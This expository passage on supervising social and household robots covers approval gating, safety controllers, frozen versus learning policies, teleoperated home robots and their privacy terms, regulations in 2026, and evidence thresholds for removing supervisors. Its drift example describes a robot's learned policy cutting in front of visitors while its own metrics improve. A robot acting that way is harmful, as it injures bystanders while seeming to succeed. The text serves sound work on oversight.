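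Designers can limit the harm from a teacher's inattention by having the robot's suggestions expire unless she approves them. The robot then does nothing when she is distracted, which is usually better than doing something tactless, though not when a child needs help. She must also tap to approve every action, so she saves less work as the robot improves. A compromise would be to let the robot nod or offer encouragement by default, but require a tap before it comments on a mistake or touches anyone.

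Airports measure their screeners' attention with a method that would also work here. Their X-ray machines occasionally insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a harmless bag and record whether the screener notices. A tutor's software could show the teacher an obviously bad suggestion now and then, and block it if she let it through. Someone could then check how often she caught them. But frequent tests would add to her work, and she might start looking for planted mistakes instead of real ones.

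### What a safety controller can guarantee

A low-level controller between the policy and the motors checks every command and overrides any that would break a fixed limit on speed, force or distance. Engineers can test the controller before the robot goes near people, and nothing the robot learns afterwards changes it.

One such limit is the *protective separation distance*, the gap a moving robot needs so that it can stop before a person reaches it. The method comes from industrial robotics. A simplified version is

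S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + U

where v_h is the speed of the person, v_r is the speed of the robot, T_r is the time the robot takes to detect the person and react, and T_s is the time it then takes to stop. B is the distance it travels while braking, and U allows for errors in measuring positions and for an arm that reaches in before the sensor notices. If the robot can't measure how fast people are moving, engineers assume that they walk towards it at 1.6 metres a second.

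Suppose the robot moves at 0.5 metres a second, reacts in 0.3 seconds, brakes evenly over another 0.3 seconds and has an allowance U of 0.2 metres. During those 0.6 seconds, the person covers 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 metres. The robot covers 0.15 metres before it reacts and 0.075 while braking. The total is

0.96 + 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.2 ≈ 1.39 metres

and more than two-thirds of it comes from the person. Driving at half the speed, with the same braking strength, reduces the distance to about 1.0 metre, because the robot stops sooner.

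A robot that kept to this rule would avoid most collisions but could do little socially. It would have to stand still whenever someone passed it in a corridor 2.4 metres wide, and it could never shake hands. Kretzschmar and colleagues' simulated robot, which moved smoothly among people, came within 0.34 metres of them on average.

Robots that touch people need limits on force and pressure, low enough that contact doesn't injure. The limits depend on the body part, since a push that is harmless to a thigh could damage an eye. Maluleke and colleagues' handshaking humanoid doesn't control how hard it presses.

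An industrial arm is usually safe once the power is off, but a two-legged robot may fall over. NEO, a household humanoid from 1X, is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. If it toppled without bending, it could hit someone standing more than a metre and a half away, which is outside the separation distance calculated above. Fortune (2025) reports that NEO sometimes falls.

Even a perfect controller of this kind would let a robot behave rudely, for example by following a stranger around a shop at a distance of two metres, blocking a doorway, or telling a child in front of the class that her answer was silly. A list of approved actions can rule out the insult, but not badly timed praise.

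### Freezing the policy

Engineers can also *freeze* the robot's policy, so that it stops learning once it leaves the laboratory. People then meet the same robot that the engineers tested. It can't pick up bad habits from users who tease it, or drift towards whatever brings approval.

Drift can happen even if nobody behaves badly. In the earlier example of a robot that can cut in front of people, cutting in is better than waiting, on average, if fewer than 6.25% of them fail to give way. Suppose the robot works in an office where 10% fail at first, so it mostly waits. It still cuts in occasionally, and after a few near misses the staff become wary of it. Once only 5% fail to give way, cutting in becomes the better choice, so the robot does it more often. The staff then become warier still and the rate falls to 2%, while the robot's own figures show its behaviour improving every week.

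Suppose one encounter in ten is with a visitor, and 20% of visitors fail to give way. The overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, which is still below the threshold, so a robot that can't tell visitors from staff will keep cutting in front of everybody and hit one visitor in five. This is an unintended result of the staff and the robot adapting sensibly to each other, without the visitors taking part.

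The same process can also be useful. A runner learns what the coach's jokes mean while the coach learns which ones she likes, and after some weeks they may work together better than they could with any policy trained on strangers. Freezing the policy prevents this benefit, though people still adapt to the robot. Freezing also preserves mistakes, so a tutor that praises children at the wrong moment will keep doing so until someone changes it.

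Many developers will probably choose something in between, in which the robots record what happens, the company retrains the policy, and a tested update replaces the old version. The company can then correct the robots' behavior without letting it change unsupervised in the home. But an update can spread a mistake quickly. If 10,000 robots each have one session a day, a new fault that occurs once in 1,000 sessions will affect about ten households on the first day. Releasing the update to 100 homes first would reduce that to about one household every ten days, but the company would have to wait at least that long for a fair chance of noticing the fault.

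### Operators in the living room

Companies have a reason to start selling household robots before they are ready, because customers' homes supply the training data. 1X opened orders for its NEO robot at $20,000 with the announcement *NEO Home Robot*. In it, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) explain that owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through a chore it doesn't know, so that it learns while doing the job. In an early test by a Wall Street Journal reporter, NEO did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Fortune.

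Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X* (2026) reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, sees these sessions as more than a stopgap. He places them at the top of a "data pyramid" because when the robot's own policy fails, an operator takes over and produces a short piece of very high-quality training data. This is close to the human-gated version of DAgger, except that the expert works from an office to control a robot in someone's home.

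SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes the expert as a 1X employee in the United States who wears a virtual-reality headset and looks through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head. The owner has to schedule the session and then let the expert connect by voice or phone. Rings of light on the robot's head change colour while someone is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and keep the robot out of rooms the owner marks.

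These protections have drawbacks. As SMARTmania points out, blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, and a robot that may not enter the bathroom can't clean it. Blurring also hides the facial expressions an operator most needs to see when teaching social behaviour. An operator who can't see whether a guest looks annoyed can't show the robot how to respond.

It is harder to tell what customers have agreed to. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms*, last updated in October 2025, require buyers to confirm that they have read and consent to the company's privacy policy. The *Privacy Policy*, also from that month, covers names, payments, cookies and use of the website, but doesn't mention the robot's cameras or its operators. Customers receive separate terms of sale when 1X invites them to buy. So in January 2026, customers who had paid a deposit had not accepted any terms about being filmed at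 home.

The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X will ask early customers to agree that operators can look into their homes, and quotes Børnich as saying that the product can't improve without their data. But TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes 1X's FAQ, where the company promises that owners can always opt out of helping to improve NEO. These statements are compatible if customers can refuse to let 1X train on their data while still letting an operator see the house, but customers need to know that these are separate decisions.

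Opting out may also come too late for data the company has already used. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer, told TechRadar that training a model on someone's data is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". An owner also can't consent on behalf of a guest, a cleaner or a teenager's friends, who may not know what the coloured lights mean.

Tau Robotics, a Californian start-up, makes the exchange more explicit. According to TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco* (2026), it cleans homes for free with Unitree G1 humanoids that operators steer in real time. In return, it records every visit in full and keeps the footage indefinitely for training. Customers can't switch the cameras off, and faces may remain visible. Its eight robots had completed nearly 100 cleanings by late 2026. Even if none of those visits had harmed anyone, the true rate of harm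 could still be as high as 3% per visit.

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry on NEO, *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025). It lists the robot's cameras, microphones and remote operators as a hazard and notes that nobody had reported actual harm. The entry dates from the week orders opened, months before any customer was due to receive a robot.

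### The rules in late 2026

Most of the rules that will govern such robots are new, unfinished or not yet in force.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Revised in 2025 | Industrial robots, including those that work beside people |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, with a final draft of its successor in the approval phase in June | Personal and commercial service robots, but not medical ones |
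| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June | Balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Machinery sold in the EU |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | AI in listed uses and in certain regulated products |
| China's first six humanoid standards | Apply from 1 April 2027 | Movement, perception, planning, handling and testing |

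The three ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes how the revision incorporated the requirements for robots that share a workspace with people. Home robots fall under ISO 13482 instead. According to ISO, the new edition of that standard sets requirements based on the conditions of physical contact between robots and people.

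Neither is written for machines that fall when they lose power. ISO 25785-1 is being written for them, but it excludes homes and robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, gives a three-year timetable from July 2025, so even the industrial standard isn't due until 2028.

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories of higher-risk machinery, according to the European Parliament's summary. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The high-risk list also includes machinery with such systems built in, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024). The regulation applies from January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency.

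Because the requirement applies to "safety functions", a network that decides when a robot must stop for a person would need outside assessment, but one that decides when to give a child a hint probably wouldn't. The Regulation therefore favors the design described above, in which a fixed controller handles safety and the learned policy works within its limits. Manufacturers can largely assess the robot's social behavior themselves.

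That assessment must take some account of how the machine behaves toward people. The Regulation's general requirements require manufacturers to consider the psychological stress that interaction with a machine may cause. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must, where relevant, respond to people appropriately in words, gestures or movements. It must also stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The Regulation doesn't define an appropriate response, so it doesn't supply the missing reward function.

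The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems relate more closely to supervision. Companies must design these systems so that overseers can stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output. If a system keeps learning after sale, its maker must guard against feedback loops, but can avoid a new assessment for planned changes by describing them in advance. A school tutor that uses a child's results to steer her learning would probably count as high-risk. An amending law in force since July has delayed these duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The ban on inferring pupils' emotions already applies.

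China has gone further in setting numerical limits on robot behaviour. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that the country's new standards recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 metres a second when a humanoid is near people. In December 2026, the industry ministry also proposed a mandatory ethics standard, though it has so far only asked for comments on whether to develop it. According to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), the standard would require informed consent, safeguards in private settings, deletion of data within set periods, and users' advance confirmation of any intimate physical contact. A robot that had learned to hug from recordings would then need a user's confirmation before hugging them.

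### When the supervisor can leave

These rules don't cover when an expert can stop approving a robot's actions. A reasonable criterion is that the robot causes no more harm without her approval than with it, and that serious harm is rare enough that the people it serves accept the risk. Before the test, developers would have to agree on what counts as serious harm, such as an injury or distress that makes someone leave the session.

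The number of suggestions a supervisor cancels is a poor guide, because a complacent supervisor would cancel almost none. Developers would learn more by having several experts rate supervised and unsupervised sessions without knowing which were which. They should also follow up with people who stopped coming, since the robot's data doesn't include their opinions.

Supervised sessions can't supply all the evidence, because the supervisor's veto keeps the robot from experiencing the consequences of its mistakes. The trials also need a stage in which she stays in the room but allows every suggestion unless it would cause serious harm, much as the fitness instructor did. An intervention would count as a failure.

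If no serious harm occurs in n independent sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. The instructor's robot led 28 sessions alone. Even if all of them had gone well, the rate of serious harm could still have been as high as about 10%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 sessions without serious harm. That is demanding but not unreasonable, since ten robots each leading ten sessions a day could complete them in 30 school days.

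All 3,000 sessions would have to use the same version of the policy. A robot that updated itself every night would have only 100 sessions per version, enough to show a rate below about 3%. Someone who wants to remove the supervisor therefore has to freeze the policy or limit its learning to what the test has covered, such as choosing among approved phrases. The sessions should also include many people who have never met the robot.

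The expert can hand over decisions gradually. Encouragement that goes wrong does little damage, so a few dozen well-rated sessions might justify letting a robot tutor encourage children without approval. Physical contact, or remarks about a child's mistakes, would need far more sessions. After an update or a move to a new age group, the expert should go back to approving these actions until the robot has built a new record. Somebody in the room should be able to stop the robot even when nobody is approving its decisions.
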